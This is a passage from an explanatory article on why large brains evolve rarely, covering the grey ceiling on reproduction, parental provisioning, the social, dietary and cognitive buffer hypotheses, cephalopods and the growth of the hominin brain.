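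The grey ceiling adds to the low-payoff explanation a risk of extinction that the energy budget of a single animal leaves out. Slightly larger brains could keep spreading within a population that was becoming less able to survive a disaster, like skill with stone tools among the macaques that are using up their shellfish. Selection might then favour a variant for thousands of generations in a lineage that was heading for extinction. If so, high intelligence is rare partly because lineages that evolved it did not last. This can apply only to animals that already breed slowly. Mice, for example, breed far too fast for the ceiling to explain why their brains are small.

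The 2009 paper also found lineages in which rmax did not fall steeply as brain size increased. These were cooperatively breeding mammals, in which individuals other than the mother help raise the young, and most birds whose chicks hatch helpless and need feeding. When a father or an older sibling brings food, the mother does less of the work of raising a large-brained offspring and can breed again sooner. Isler and van Schaik argued that this is why large brains evolved independently many more times in birds than in mammals.

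Birds get more help raising their young than mammals do. Both parents provide for the young in about 90 per cent of bird species, whereas in more than 80 per cent of mammal species only the mother does. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* reports cooperative breeding in 15 to 25 per cent of birds and 2.5 to 3 per cent of mammals. It attributes the difference to milk, which only mothers can produce, so a mammal's relatives have fewer ways to help.

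Isler and van Schaik (2012), in *Allomaternal care, life history and brain size evolution in mammals*, looked for the same effect in 445 mammal species. Species whose mothers get more help raising their young tended to have larger brains, both across placental mammals and separately within land carnivores and rodents, after controlling for factors such as diet and nocturnal habits. Nonhuman primates were an exception, because those that receive help use it to breed faster and have smaller brains than those that raise their young alone.

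Isler and van Schaik think this is because primate helpers mostly carry infants instead of feeding them, and because much of a primate's brain growth takes place in the womb, where only the mother can supply it. The explanation is reasonable, but the hypothesis still has a weakness, because its support comes from carnivores, rodents and birds, while the closest living relatives of humans show the opposite pattern.

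The kind of helper also seems to matter. Across mammals, brain size is more strongly linked to care by fathers than to care by other helpers. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that this is because a father who helps does so every time, whereas the number of other helpers varies from year to year, and brain growth cannot be postponed until more help is available. According to the University of Zurich's summary of the research, humans are exceptional in having dependable help from both fathers and many other people, which let them combine the largest brain for their body size with shorter intervals between births than other apes.

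### Where the ceiling falls for an ape

In a separate 2012 paper, Isler and van Schaik estimated how large a brain an animal that lives like an ape could have. They combined comparisons among living mammals with simulations based on the life tables of wild apes, which record how likely a female is to die or give birth at each age. As the brain gets larger, first births come later and the gaps between births lengthen, until a population can no longer sustain itself. They put this limit at a brain volume of about 600 to 700 cubic centimetres, a figure they call tentative and conservative.

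Living apes fall below that range. In the measurements that Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues compiled, chimpanzees average 368 cubic centimetres and western gorillas 490. *Homo habilis*, at 624, falls inside the range, and *Homo erectus*, at 991, is well above it. Modern humans average 1,349. If the estimate is right, *Homo erectus* could not have persisted with the life history of an ape whose mothers raise their young alone.

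Isler and van Schaik also estimated birth intervals and population doubling times for extinct relatives of humans, with and without cooperative breeding. They concluded that extensive help could have allowed early *Homo* to exceed the upper limit on brain size, especially if others fed both the mother and her dependent children. In the worked example above, if helpers shortened the slow species' birth interval from five years to three, its rmax would rise from 0.041 to 0.063. Its population could then grow faster than that of the fast species, even though its females would still have their first baby three years later than the fast species' females.

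The estimate extrapolates from living species to brain sizes that no living ape except humans has, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. It also depends on the death rates of wild apes today, which may differ from those of human ancestors. Cooperative breeding also did not guarantee survival. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues point out that every species of *Homo* except modern humans is extinct, and suggest that changes in climate and habitat may have eroded the protection that shared care provided.

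The upper limit on brain size varies among animals. CARTA, a research centre on human origins, defines the grey ceiling only as the limit for human ancestors with an ape-like way of life. Elephants have brains several times larger than that limit, but they also have much larger bodies and different chances of dying at each age.

A different limit appears in how brain size changes with body size. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that brain size rises more slowly with body size among the largest mammals than among smaller ones. The relationship is curved even on a logarithmic scale, where biologists had routinely fitted a straight line. *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend*, from the University of Reading, quotes Baker calling this a "curious ceiling" and reporting similar curvature in birds. In Genetic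 Literacy Project's *The bigger the animal, the bigger its brain?* (2024), the researchers say that neither the energy a large brain uses nor the density of its neurons explains the curve.

The grey ceiling concerns how fast a population can grow, but the curve relating brain size to body size still affects the evidence for it. A regression that corrects for body size with a straight line will give the wrong expected brain size for the largest animals, which are also among the slowest breeders.

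### What parents can supply

Earlier, the biologist Robert Martin noticed that, across placental mammals, brain size and metabolic rate rise with body size in the same proportion. He proposed the maternal energy hypothesis, which held that the resources a mother channels to her embryo limit the size of its brain. On this view, an animal's way of life has only a secondary influence on its brain, and relative brain size need not correspond closely to any particular ability.

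Early tests counted against the idea that the mother's energy supply to the embryo determines brain size. In a large sample of mammals, a mother's metabolic rate did not predict the size of her newborn's brain or the length of her pregnancy, although Martin disputed this. The pattern in birds also conflicts with the idea. Ducklings and other chicks that can feed themselves soon after hatching have well-developed brains when they hatch, but they grow up to have smaller brains for their bodies than birds that hatch helpless. If the mother's supply were decisive, one would expect the reverse.

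Martin later broadened the hypothesis to include milk, and this version fits the evidence better. Robert Barton and Isabella Capellini found that in mammals, brain growth before birth correlates with the length of pregnancy, and brain growth after birth with the length of suckling. In their parental provisioning hypothesis, van Schaik and colleagues broadened it again to include all the energy that mothers, fathers and helpers invest in the young, whether through eggs, pregnancy, milk, food, carrying or warmth. They also treat this investment as evolving along with the brain, whereas Martin treated the mother's supply as a fixed constraint.

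The timing of brain growth fits the hypothesis. In vertebrates generally, the brain grows quickly while parents supply the energy, and its growth slows sharply when the young animal has to support itself. In birds that hatch helpless, the brain is full-sized by the time the chick leaves the nest, so the parents have supplied the energy for all of the brain's growth. In most fish, the parents' supply ends with the yolk, and fast brain growth ends soon after hatching.

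Comparisons between species also support this. A study of 1,176 bird species found that the length of time parents provide for their young evolved together with adult brain size. The number of carers made no difference, which suggests that in birds the duration of support matters more than the number of helpers. Among sharks and their relatives, species whose embryos receive nourishment beyond the yolk have larger brains for their size, but this relationship does not hold in species heavier than about 100 kilograms.

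Van Schaik and colleagues also argue that extended provisioning by parents made large brains possible in warm-blooded animals, whose brains are on average about ten times as large as those of fish, amphibians and reptiles. They predicted that brain size should rise more steeply with body size across species in lineages where parents provide more, because those lineages are freer to evolve larger brains.

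The prediction holds within birds, where the slope is steeper in families whose chicks hatch helpless than in families whose chicks feed themselves. It holds less clearly across vertebrates. The slopes are 0.57 for birds and 0.59 for mammals, against 0.50 for ray-finned fish, 0.46 for amphibians and 0.41 for sharks and their relatives. Reptiles have a slope of 0.56, almost the same as birds, yet most do nothing for their young after laying eggs. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that reptiles can keep warm by basking, which may be relevant but was not part of the prediction.

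Another result from the bird study bears on the low-payoff explanation. Group size, the length of social bonds and most features of a species' ecological niche had almost no remaining connection with brain size after the study controlled for parental provisioning. One interpretation is that brain size is limited more by how much food and care parents can provide than by what adults could do with a larger brain. Van Schaik and colleagues also suggest that the same abilities may help birds both provision their young and meet social and ecological demands, and that researchers can measure provisioning more precisely. For example, a bird that forages well can raise large-brained chicks partly because it has a large brain itself.

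### Whether large brains cause slow lives

Late maturity and small families, like long lives, are associated with large brains but may not result from them.

Hawkes and Finlay (2018), in *Mammalian brain development and our grandmothering life history*, give reason to think that slow life histories lead to large brains, rather than the other way round. They report that adult brain size in mammals depends precisely on how long the brain takes to develop, and that brain development is highly regular, while body growth varies much more. If fewer adults died from causes they could not avoid, selection might favour a slower, longer life for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and a larger brain would follow from the longer development. Slow breeding would then be part of the slow life that produced the brain, and it would be wrong to count all of it as a drawback of intelligence.

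Evidence on lifespan fits neither account neatly. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports that relative brain size explains about 13 per cent of the variation in lifespan across mammals, after controlling for body size and shared ancestry, but only about 4 per cent in birds. The paper suggests that the link is weaker in birds because shared parental care spares them much of the trade-off between brain growth and reproduction. Zoo records from 244 parrot species do show that larger-brained species live longer. The length of development made no difference in these species, which counts against the idea that parrots live long merely because their brains take time to grow.

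Breeding experiments can establish the direction of causation. The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring than the smaller-brained lines, so selection for brain size can lower fertility in at least one species. This doesn't show how much of an ape's slow reproduction is due to its brain, and nobody can run the same experiment on apes.

A larger brain may also help the young survive, which would offset some of the loss. Van Schaik and colleagues compared 18 primate species living in undisturbed habitats and found that the young of species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive to breeding age, even though they took longer to reach it. The researchers attribute this to parents feeding and protecting their young for longer. The analysis is preliminary and unpublished, but if it holds up in other animals, calculations that assume equal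 survival across species overstate the disadvantage of a large brain.

### Extinction among large-brained species

A low rmax slows a species' recovery from a population crash, but this matters less if crashes are rare. Van Schaik and colleagues cite evidence that larger-brained primates and birds have steadier populations, and infer that they are less likely to die out locally. However, large-brained species also tend to live at low densities. British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* describes a comparison of 656 land mammals in which larger species with bigger brains and specialised diets lived at lower densities, most clearly among primates and meat-eaters. A sparse population can lose fewer members before it dies out. Deciding whether steadier populations outweigh slow recovery and low numbers would require data on how long species last.

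Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues studied whether general intelligence is related to how long primate species last. They gave 68 living species other than humans a general-intelligence score, G, based on the number of published observations of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food, adjusted for how heavily researchers have studied each species. They then used the relationship between G and brain volume to estimate scores for 68 extinct species from the size of their braincases. Finally, they compared the scores with branch lengths in a dated family tree, which show how long each species lasted before it died out, or how long it has existed so far.

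Higher G scores went with shorter branches. An increase of one standard deviation in G corresponded to a decrease of 0.35 standard deviations in the logarithm of branch length. The pattern also appeared among the extinct species alone after the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values, though it only just reached the conventional threshold of statistical significance. This looks like direct support for the grey ceiling, since it is based on species survival rather than a calculated growth rate.

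There are good reasons to read it cautiously. Every extinct species has a score derived from its braincase, so the fossil scores provide no evidence about intelligence independent of brain size. The original scores are also noisy. Olive baboons and yellow baboons have brains of almost the same volume, yet their scores differ by more than a standard deviation. Anthropologists have also studied the fossils of human relatives more intensively than those of most other primates. If they have divided those fossils into species more finely as well, large-brained species will appear to have lasted less time than they did.

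Branch length also depends on how often lineages split, because each split starts new branches. When Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues modelled extinction and the formation of new species separately in the extinct species, higher G was associated with faster rates of both. A group of species can therefore persist despite losing members quickly, if new species form fast enough to replace them.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues also doubt that a low rmax is the cause. Slow-breeding species tend to live in stable numbers and invest heavily in each offspring, and some can modify their surroundings, all of which may protect them. They suggest instead that general intelligence is vulnerable because it depends on so many genes that harmful mutations have unusually many ways to damage it. Their data do not test this proposal against the grey ceiling, and either one could make species go extinct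 sooner. Neither would by itself make clever primates scarce, because they also formed new species faster in the same analysis.

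## When a larger brain pays: social life, foraging and changing environments

If larger brains usually lower fitness, the lineages that evolved them should have had uses for them that other lineages lacked. Biologists have focused on three possible uses: managing life in a group, finding food that takes skill to get, and surviving in unfamiliar or changing conditions. Each implies that large brains will go with a particular way of life, which researchers have mostly tested by comparing species. But every proposal has evidence in its favour, as Dunbar and Shultz observed in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017).

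### Living in groups

According to the social brain hypothesis, the demands of social life selected for larger brains. In Dunbar and Shultz's version, primates live in groups mainly as a defence against predators, and they need large brains to keep those groups together. A nursing mother may need to keep feeding when the others want to rest, and unless somebody gives way, the group drifts apart, as herds of hoofed animals often do. Group members also compete for food, and the stress of crowding can make females infertile. A primate therefore has to restrain its impulses and maintain relationships that make the competition bearable. On this account, a large brain protects a primate from predators indirectly, by making group life possible.

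An older version, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, held that primates evolved large brains to outwit their companions. Deception is more frequent in primates with a relatively large neocortex. Dunbar and Shultz object that being exploited is a reason to leave a group, so this version cannot explain why primates stay. But if predators make leaving dangerous, primates could stay despite being exploited and still be under pressure to outwit each other.

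Among primates, species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, and especially a larger neocortex. In *Understanding primate brain evolution* (2007), Dunbar and Shultz investigated the causes with path analysis, which uses a set of regressions to compare possible chains of cause and effect. They concluded that body size, metabolic rate and life history limit brain evolution but do not determine the size of the neocortex or the group, which evolved together. A species also needs a diet that can feed a large brain and a life slow enough to grow and train one. In their 2017 account of the model, predation risk favours larger groups, larger groups favour social skill, and social skill requires a larger neocortex. Better foraging is a by-product, but a necessary one because it helps feed the brain.

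Path analysis can show that a causal explanation fits the data, but other explanations may fit too, and when two traits evolve together, they leave little evidence of which changed first. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) found that changes in primates' body size seem to have come before changes in brain size, and that the brains of monkeys and apes then kept growing beyond what their bodies required. This sequence does not show whether larger groups or better food prompted the extra growth.

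Experiments can measure social skill directly instead of inferring it from brain size. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 animals from six primate species. Species that typically live in larger groups did better on a social task but no better on a non-social one. This is consistent with group life favouring social skill in particular, although with six species there are only six group sizes to compare.

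Outside the primates, the link with group size often disappears. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) found no link between sociality and overall brain size relative to body size. It also reports that an earlier trend, which suggested that social carnivores had relatively larger brains, vanished when researchers left out the dog family. Bears and members of the weasel family are largely solitary, yet they have relatively large brains. More social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, but a relatively smaller cerebellum, so measuring only the whole brain could hide a real effect.

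*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) lists other exceptions. Solitary reptiles have larger relative brain sizes than social ones. Solitary African mole-rats have larger absolute brain sizes than social species, though differences in body size complicate that comparison. Birds that live in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger relative brain sizes than solitary birds or birds in large flocks.

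In *The evolution of the social brain* (2007), Dunbar and Shultz compared birds with four orders of mammals and found that, outside the primates, relative brain size is associated mainly with pairbonding. They therefore argue that group size is the wrong measure for most animals. Birds that keep the same partner for life have larger brains than birds that find a new one each year, and monogamous hoofed mammals have larger brains than promiscuous ones. Because the males of these monogamous mammals do not help raise their young, shared parenting cannot explain the difference. Dunbar and Shultz attribute it to the demands of coordinating with a partner.

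The evidence from birds is less secure. In the study of 1,176 bird species described earlier, the length of social bonds had almost no connection with brain size once researchers accounted for parental provisioning. A hypothesis that predicts large groups will matter in monkeys and pair bonds in birds is also harder to refute than one that makes the same prediction for all animals. Still, large brains plausibly help animals with social life. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition, both between and within species, though most of its evidence came from mammals and birds.

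### Fruit as a problem and as fuel

Fruit could favour a large brain for two different reasons. Ripe fruit is scattered, available only briefly and often protected by a tough skin, so an animal that remembers where and when to look will eat better. Fruit is also richer in energy than leaves, so it can supply the energy for a brain that evolved for some other purpose. This second reason explains how an animal could meet the energy needs of a large brain, as the expensive brain hypothesis requires, but only the first explains how the brain benefits the animal.

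In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to KPBS (2017). Group size and mating system did not explain the differences in brain size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that eating fruit may both demand more flexible thinking and supply some of the energy for it. The 25 per cent difference could therefore reflect either effect or both.

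Walker, Burger and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of brain size and juvenile periods in primates*, compared 67 primate species by home range, the area an animal uses, and by the share of fruit and seeds in its diet. After they allowed for shared ancestry, primates with larger home ranges had larger brains relative to body size, but the share of fruit and seeds made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that foraging favours larger brains because it requires navigation and memory, rather than because richer food supplies the energy a larger brain needs. The evidence is weak because a large-brained animal needs more food and may have to travel further to find it, so the larger brain could be the cause of the larger home range.

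Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, tested whether fruit-eaters had evolved larger brains or leaf-eaters smaller ones. They reconstructed past changes in diet and mating system on a family tree of 128 primate species and estimated how brain size responded. The results fitted smaller brains in leaf-eaters better than larger brains in fruit-eaters. Over the 73 million years the tree covers, a leaf-eating lineage would end up with a brain 36 to almost 50 per cent smaller than that of a similar lineage that did not specialise in leaves, depending on its mating system. The standard errors are about as large as the estimates behind these percentages, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

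Grabowski and colleagues think leaf-eaters may have diverted energy from the brain to the large digestive system that leaves require. Alternatively, large brains may have helped ancestral primates find fruit, so lineages that stopped eating fruit would no longer have needed them. The low-payoff explanation predicts that brains would shrink in either case.

In this analysis, diet and two social factors, mating system and group size, together explained about a third of the variation in brain size not explained by body size. Lineages with more complex mating systems tended to evolve larger brains, but a doubling of group size was associated with a 2.7 per cent smaller brain.

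Diet and social life are hard to separate, partly because each affects the other. *Colobus* monkeys eat leaves and spend much of their time resting while they ferment them. According to Dunbar and Shultz, they therefore have too little time for the grooming that would hold a large group together. The related *Piliocolobus* monkeys eat more fruit and live in larger groups. Someone comparing these monkeys could mistake an effect of social life for an effect of eating fruit, or the reverse.

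Dunbar and Shultz also doubt that clever foraging can explain large brains throughout the primates. Species with larger brains invent more new ways of getting food, but most primate species show none of these inventions, while a few show many. Brain size varies gradually even among the species that show none. Tool use and other inventions may well make a large brain worth having for chimpanzees, but most primates must get some other benefit from theirs.

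### Large brains in solitary animals

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are useful for testing these ideas because they have some of the largest brains for their body size of any invertebrates, yet most live alone. These cephalopods last shared an ancestor with vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. Many eat members of their own species, and many die after breeding once. They give their young little or no care, so parental provisioning cannot explain their large brains.

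Basava and colleagues based their predictions on an existing mathematical model. It assumes that a larger brain in itself reduces fitness but stores more useful knowledge, which raises fitness by helping an animal survive or reproduce. An animal can learn from others or by trial and error. The model was built to explain social learning, but it also produced large-brained animals that learned alone, provided that knowledge helped them get enough food from their surroundings. Basava and colleagues called this the asocial brain hypothesis. It predicts that solitary learners will have larger brains in richer, more complex habitats, and that living with others will make little difference to brain size or even be associated with smaller brains.

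They registered these predictions in advance and collected data on 79 species, measuring the volume of the central nervous system and the length of the mantle, the main part of the body. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations of log brain volume, adjusted for body size, shared ancestry and how much each species had been studied. Each depth effect is for an increase of one standard deviation in log depth. Each interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true effect if the model is right.

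| Comparison | Estimated effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious rather than solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Cephalopods that live on the seafloor or in shallower water tended to have larger brains. Food is generally more plentiful in these habitats, and there are more kinds of animals to eat or avoid. Gregarious species did not have larger brains. The estimated relationship between gregariousness and brain size stayed negative among the 54 species of squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives alone, so large-brained, solitary octopuses did not explain the whole result.

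The interval for social life does not rule out a small benefit. Swimming in a school is also very different from keeping allies in a baboon troop, so the study is a poor test of whether complex relationships favour large brains. Its more important result is that large brains can evolve without such relationships or a long life.

The ecological result also has gaps. Basava and colleagues had no direct measure of available calories, so the link with the seafloor could reflect plentiful food, harder problems or both. The link with fruit in primates leaves the same question open. Cleverer species may also have moved to the seafloor because they could exploit it, or some other trait may have evolved alongside both intelligence and seafloor living. Predators may matter too, because these animals have soft bodies and rely on camouflage and other elaborate defences, but the data on predators were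 too sparse for a reliable test. The study covered 79 species, about a tenth of those alive today.

### Unfamiliar and changing conditions

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, larger brains help animals survive unfamiliar or changing conditions. A bird that can switch to a new food in a bad winter may live to breed again, and the extra breeding seasons can make up for the time it spent growing its brain. The hypothesis predicts that large-brained species will live longer and do better in places new to them.

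Large-brained mammals and birds tend to live longer, but long lives may have evolved before large brains. In birds, however, *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* found that most of the diversity in brain size evolved before most of the diversity in lifespan. This order is consistent with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which requires large brains to have evolved first. Maximum lifespan is an imperfect measure of the survival benefit, because some records come from captive animals, which face few of the dangers that a flexible mind would help them escape.

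The link between larger brains and longer lives also has exceptions. Basava and colleagues cite an analysis of whales and dolphins in which species with larger brains had shorter lives. The cephalopods they studied have large brains but live only briefly, so flexible behaviour can apparently be beneficial without a long life, which the cognitive buffer hypothesis does not predict.

Birds that people have released in new regions offer a more direct test, since the birds did not choose a place that suited them. The bird longevity study cites a review reporting that species with larger brains are better at surviving in novel conditions, which supports the hypothesis. But people choose which species to release and how many birds, and a common, hardy species may get more chances to establish itself than a delicate one. Researchers have to account for those choices before attributing a species'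 success to its brain size.

Carnivores with larger brains relative to body size tend to have larger home ranges but smaller geographic ranges. Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022) found this in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, which tested 13 possible influences on relative brain size in 124 land-dwelling species. No social measure appeared in the best model for carnivores as a whole. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a larger brain helps a carnivore deal with its particular environment, but that its energy use is a handicap when the species spreads into new ones. If so, the benefit of being able to solve unfamiliar problems does not always outweigh the extra energy a larger brain needs.

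### Why the comparisons disagree

Body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in brain size among primates, so all these explanations compete over a small remainder. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, showed how easily the winner can change. They took 40 primate species and six common predictors, and ran a regression for every combination of them, always including body weight. Six predictors make 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and each predictor appears in 32. They did this once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex. These are the results for four of the predictors:

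| Predictor | Significant for whole brain | Significant for neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Foraging and other innovations | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

A researcher who measured whole brains would usually conclude that diet mattered and group size did not, while one who measured the neocortex would always conclude the opposite. The choice of data also changed the results. When Wartel and colleagues repeated DeCasien and colleagues' 2017 analysis with updated diet data, the effect of fruit was no longer significant. When they changed the brain measurements instead, group size became significant.

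They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the estimated natural limit of about 150 people in a human group, which is extrapolated from the relationship between neocortex and group size in other primates. With more data and a correction for shared ancestry, the estimate fell to 22. Its 95 per cent prediction interval ran from 0.000001 to more than 300 million, which is too wide to establish any limit.

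Some of the apparent contradictions may arise because studies use different measures of brain size. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022), Shultz and Dunbar combined 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour was consistently associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, whereas diet and life history were associated with relative brain size. Walker and colleagues had found a similar split: home range predicted relative brain size, while group size was the best predictor of neocortex size relative to the rest of the brain. Because the 2022 analysis pooled significance values, it measures how consistent the findings are, not how large the effects are. It also overstates the amount of independent support, since many primate studies reuse the same set of brain measurements.

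Correlated causes create another problem. Suppose that group life selects for a large brain, but only fruit-eaters get enough energy to support one. Both factors would be necessary, yet a regression that includes both might show an effect for only one. Dunbar and Shultz therefore object to treating a source of benefit, such as group life, and a limit on brain size, such as diet, as rival explanations. The objection is sound, but it does not establish which variable is the benefit and which is the limit, and DeCasien could just as reasonably treat fruit as a source of benefit.

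Evolution also takes time, but Grabowski and colleagues point out that the usual statistical method assumes a species adapts at once to a change of diet or mating system. A monkey species that recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have the brain size of a fruit-eater, and it would then count as evidence that diet makes no difference. Using a method that estimates the delay, they found that brain size responds slowly across primates as a whole but much faster in the monkeys of Central and South America, so results can also depend on which primates a study includes.

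Finally, few of these studies measure intelligence. Shultz and Dunbar note that researchers have given cognitive tests to fewer than two dozen of the roughly 250 primate species. Basava and colleagues describe a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control in experiments, but relative brain size was not a strong predictor and group size did not predict it. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) argues that measuring particular brain regions and mental operations would reveal more than measuring the size of the whole brain.

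### Individual skill and reproductive success

Selection acts on differences between individuals, so the most direct evidence would show that cleverer animals leave more descendants than others in the same population. Dunbar and Shultz cite one field study of whether foraging decisions affect fitness, in which Altmann compared what young female baboons ate around weaning age with a diet calculated to be the best available in energy and protein. Females whose diets were closer to it lived longer, bred for more years and had more offspring, including more that survived their first year.

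The relationship was very regular, but the study included only six females. A good diet is also not a measure of intelligence. A young baboon may eat well because her mother has high rank or because she was born in a good year, and either could help her breed later regardless of her intelligence.

There is more evidence about social life. Female baboons with more social partners live longer and are more fertile, and those with more grooming partners cope better with stress. This shows that relationships are valuable, as the social brain hypothesis requires, but not that intelligence produced them, because healthy or high-ranking females may attract more partners. A stronger test would measure learning or social skill before the animals breed, account for health and rank, and then count surviving offspring. Even a positive result would need to be weighed against the disadvantages of the extra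 brain tissue to show that a larger brain is a net benefit.

### Lifespan and the ability to use knowledge

A simple calculation shows why the same ability can pay in one species and not in another. Suppose that a skill takes L years to learn and then raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction b, while the brain tissue behind it lowers reproductive success by a fraction c throughout life. If a fraction p of the animals survive each year, whatever their age, then p^L of an animal's expected lifetime comes after it has learned the skill. If the animal can act on only a share a of what it learns, the net effect on its reproductive success is roughly

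net effect = a × b × p^L − c

The calculation assumes that the population is stable, that births are spread evenly over life and that the skill does not change survival. The following invented animals all have b = 0.10 and c = 0.04.

| Invented animal | Survive each year | Time to learn | Share of knowledge it can use | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, slow learner | 90% | 2 years | all | +4.1% |
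| Short-lived, slow learner | 50% | 2 years | all | −1.5% |
| Short-lived, fast learner | 50% | 2 months | all | +4.9% |
| Long-lived, with few ways to use the skill | 90% | 2 years | one third | −1.3% |

The payoff from a larger brain depends on how long an animal lives compared with how long it takes to learn, which may explain how short-lived cephalopods benefit from large brains. Basava and colleagues expect animals that learn alone to start using their knowledge early, because they have no store of other animals' discoveries to absorb. The payoff also depends on the body, since knowing where nuts are is of little use to an animal that cannot open them. The model behind the asocial brain hypothesis treats the ability to manipulate things as one of the conditions that make individual learning effective. The value of b will be small in niches where food is easy to find or where predators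 kill clever and stupid animals alike.

A lineage may meet one of these conditions and fail another, so large brains could be rare even if each condition is fairly common. That supports the low-payoff explanation, but the known conditions predict brain size only loosely. Michaud and colleagues' best model for carnivores explained only 12 per cent of the variation in relative brain size. Better measurements of food, danger and learning might explain much of the rest, but so might a shortage of suitable variants.

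## How the human lineage came to afford its brain

Hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, started with brains about the size of an ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain volume of 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus* and roughly 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. If the drawbacks of a large brain outweighed its benefits for most other mammals, then either the drawbacks became smaller for hominins or the benefits became greater. Each change could also have encouraged the other.

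Brains did not grow large in every hominin lineage. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made stone tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. Tool-making hominins could evidently survive until recently with small brains, so an explanation of brain growth has to account for what was different about the lineages in which it happened.

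### Meat, fire and shared food

Isler and van Schaik list several changes that would have made a large brain easier to support. Stone tools date from about 2.6 million years ago, and cut marks on the bones of large animals at Gona, in Ethiopia, date from about 2.5 million years ago. Meat supplied concentrated energy that was easy to digest. By 1.8 million years ago, *Homo erectus* walked more efficiently than earlier hominins, hunted or scavenged big game in groups, and used weapons against predators. Because fewer individuals died early, slow learning became more worthwhile. Tools and body fat helped early humans survive the seasons when food was scarce.

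Most of these advantages required some intelligence, so they explain how brain growth could continue better than they explain how it began. Isler and van Schaik therefore looked for a starting point that was unique to humans and did not require a large brain. They propose that cooperative hunting may have led to cooperative breeding, which they think raised the grey ceiling. Hunters cannot eat a large carcass in one sitting, so some of the meat would have reached mothers and children.

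This is plausible, but male chimpanzees in the Taï forest also hunt together, and their brains have stayed small. The order of events is also uncertain because *Homo* fossils are scarce between 2.5 and 2 million years ago, so a trait that seems to appear 1.8 million years ago may be much older.

Cooking would have helped by making food softer and easier to digest. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that *Homo erectus* was already cooking nearly two million years ago. But González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that researchers think control of fire arose or became established in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. The brain of *Homo erectus* had reached around 1,000 cubic centimetres before then. Unless people cooked earlier but left few traces, cooking explains the brain's later growth better than its early growth.

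### Culture and the value of learning

Richer food makes a brain easier to feed, and culture can make it more useful. An animal that learns alone stops when it runs out of things it can discover for itself. With cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what the last one knew, a young learner can keep acquiring useful skills for many years. In the earlier calculation of when a skill is worth learning, teaching reduces L, the time needed to learn the skill, and accumulated knowledge raises b, the skill's value.

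Culture could also make brain growth reinforce itself. Cleverer hominins would have added more to the shared stock of knowledge, making a brain that could absorb it more worthwhile. Growth should then have sped up, and it seems to have done so. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in more recent lineages. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found acceleration, after allowing for body size. Its best statistical model combined acceleration with a trend towards larger brains, but acceleration without the trend fitted almost as well. Neither result shows that culture was the cause, because a food supply that kept improving could produce the same pattern.

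Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether selection steadily favoured larger brains. They tested six evolutionary models against three-dimensional measurements of 87 fossil skulls (University of Tübingen, *Larger Brain, Smaller Face*, 2026). Random change and long periods of stability fitted the differences between skulls better than steady selection in one direction. They suggest that brains grew in phases when limits on their size loosened, mainly because new technology gave people access to more food.

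Their result does not rule out selection for larger brains, as the university acknowledges in its summary, and 87 skulls spread over two million years may be too few to reveal weak or intermittent selection. An organ that uses a fifth of the body's energy can drift towards a larger size only if its benefits roughly make up for that energy use. Even if brains grew through random change, researchers would still need to explain why larger brains had stopped being a serious handicap.

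### A model of how a body should grow

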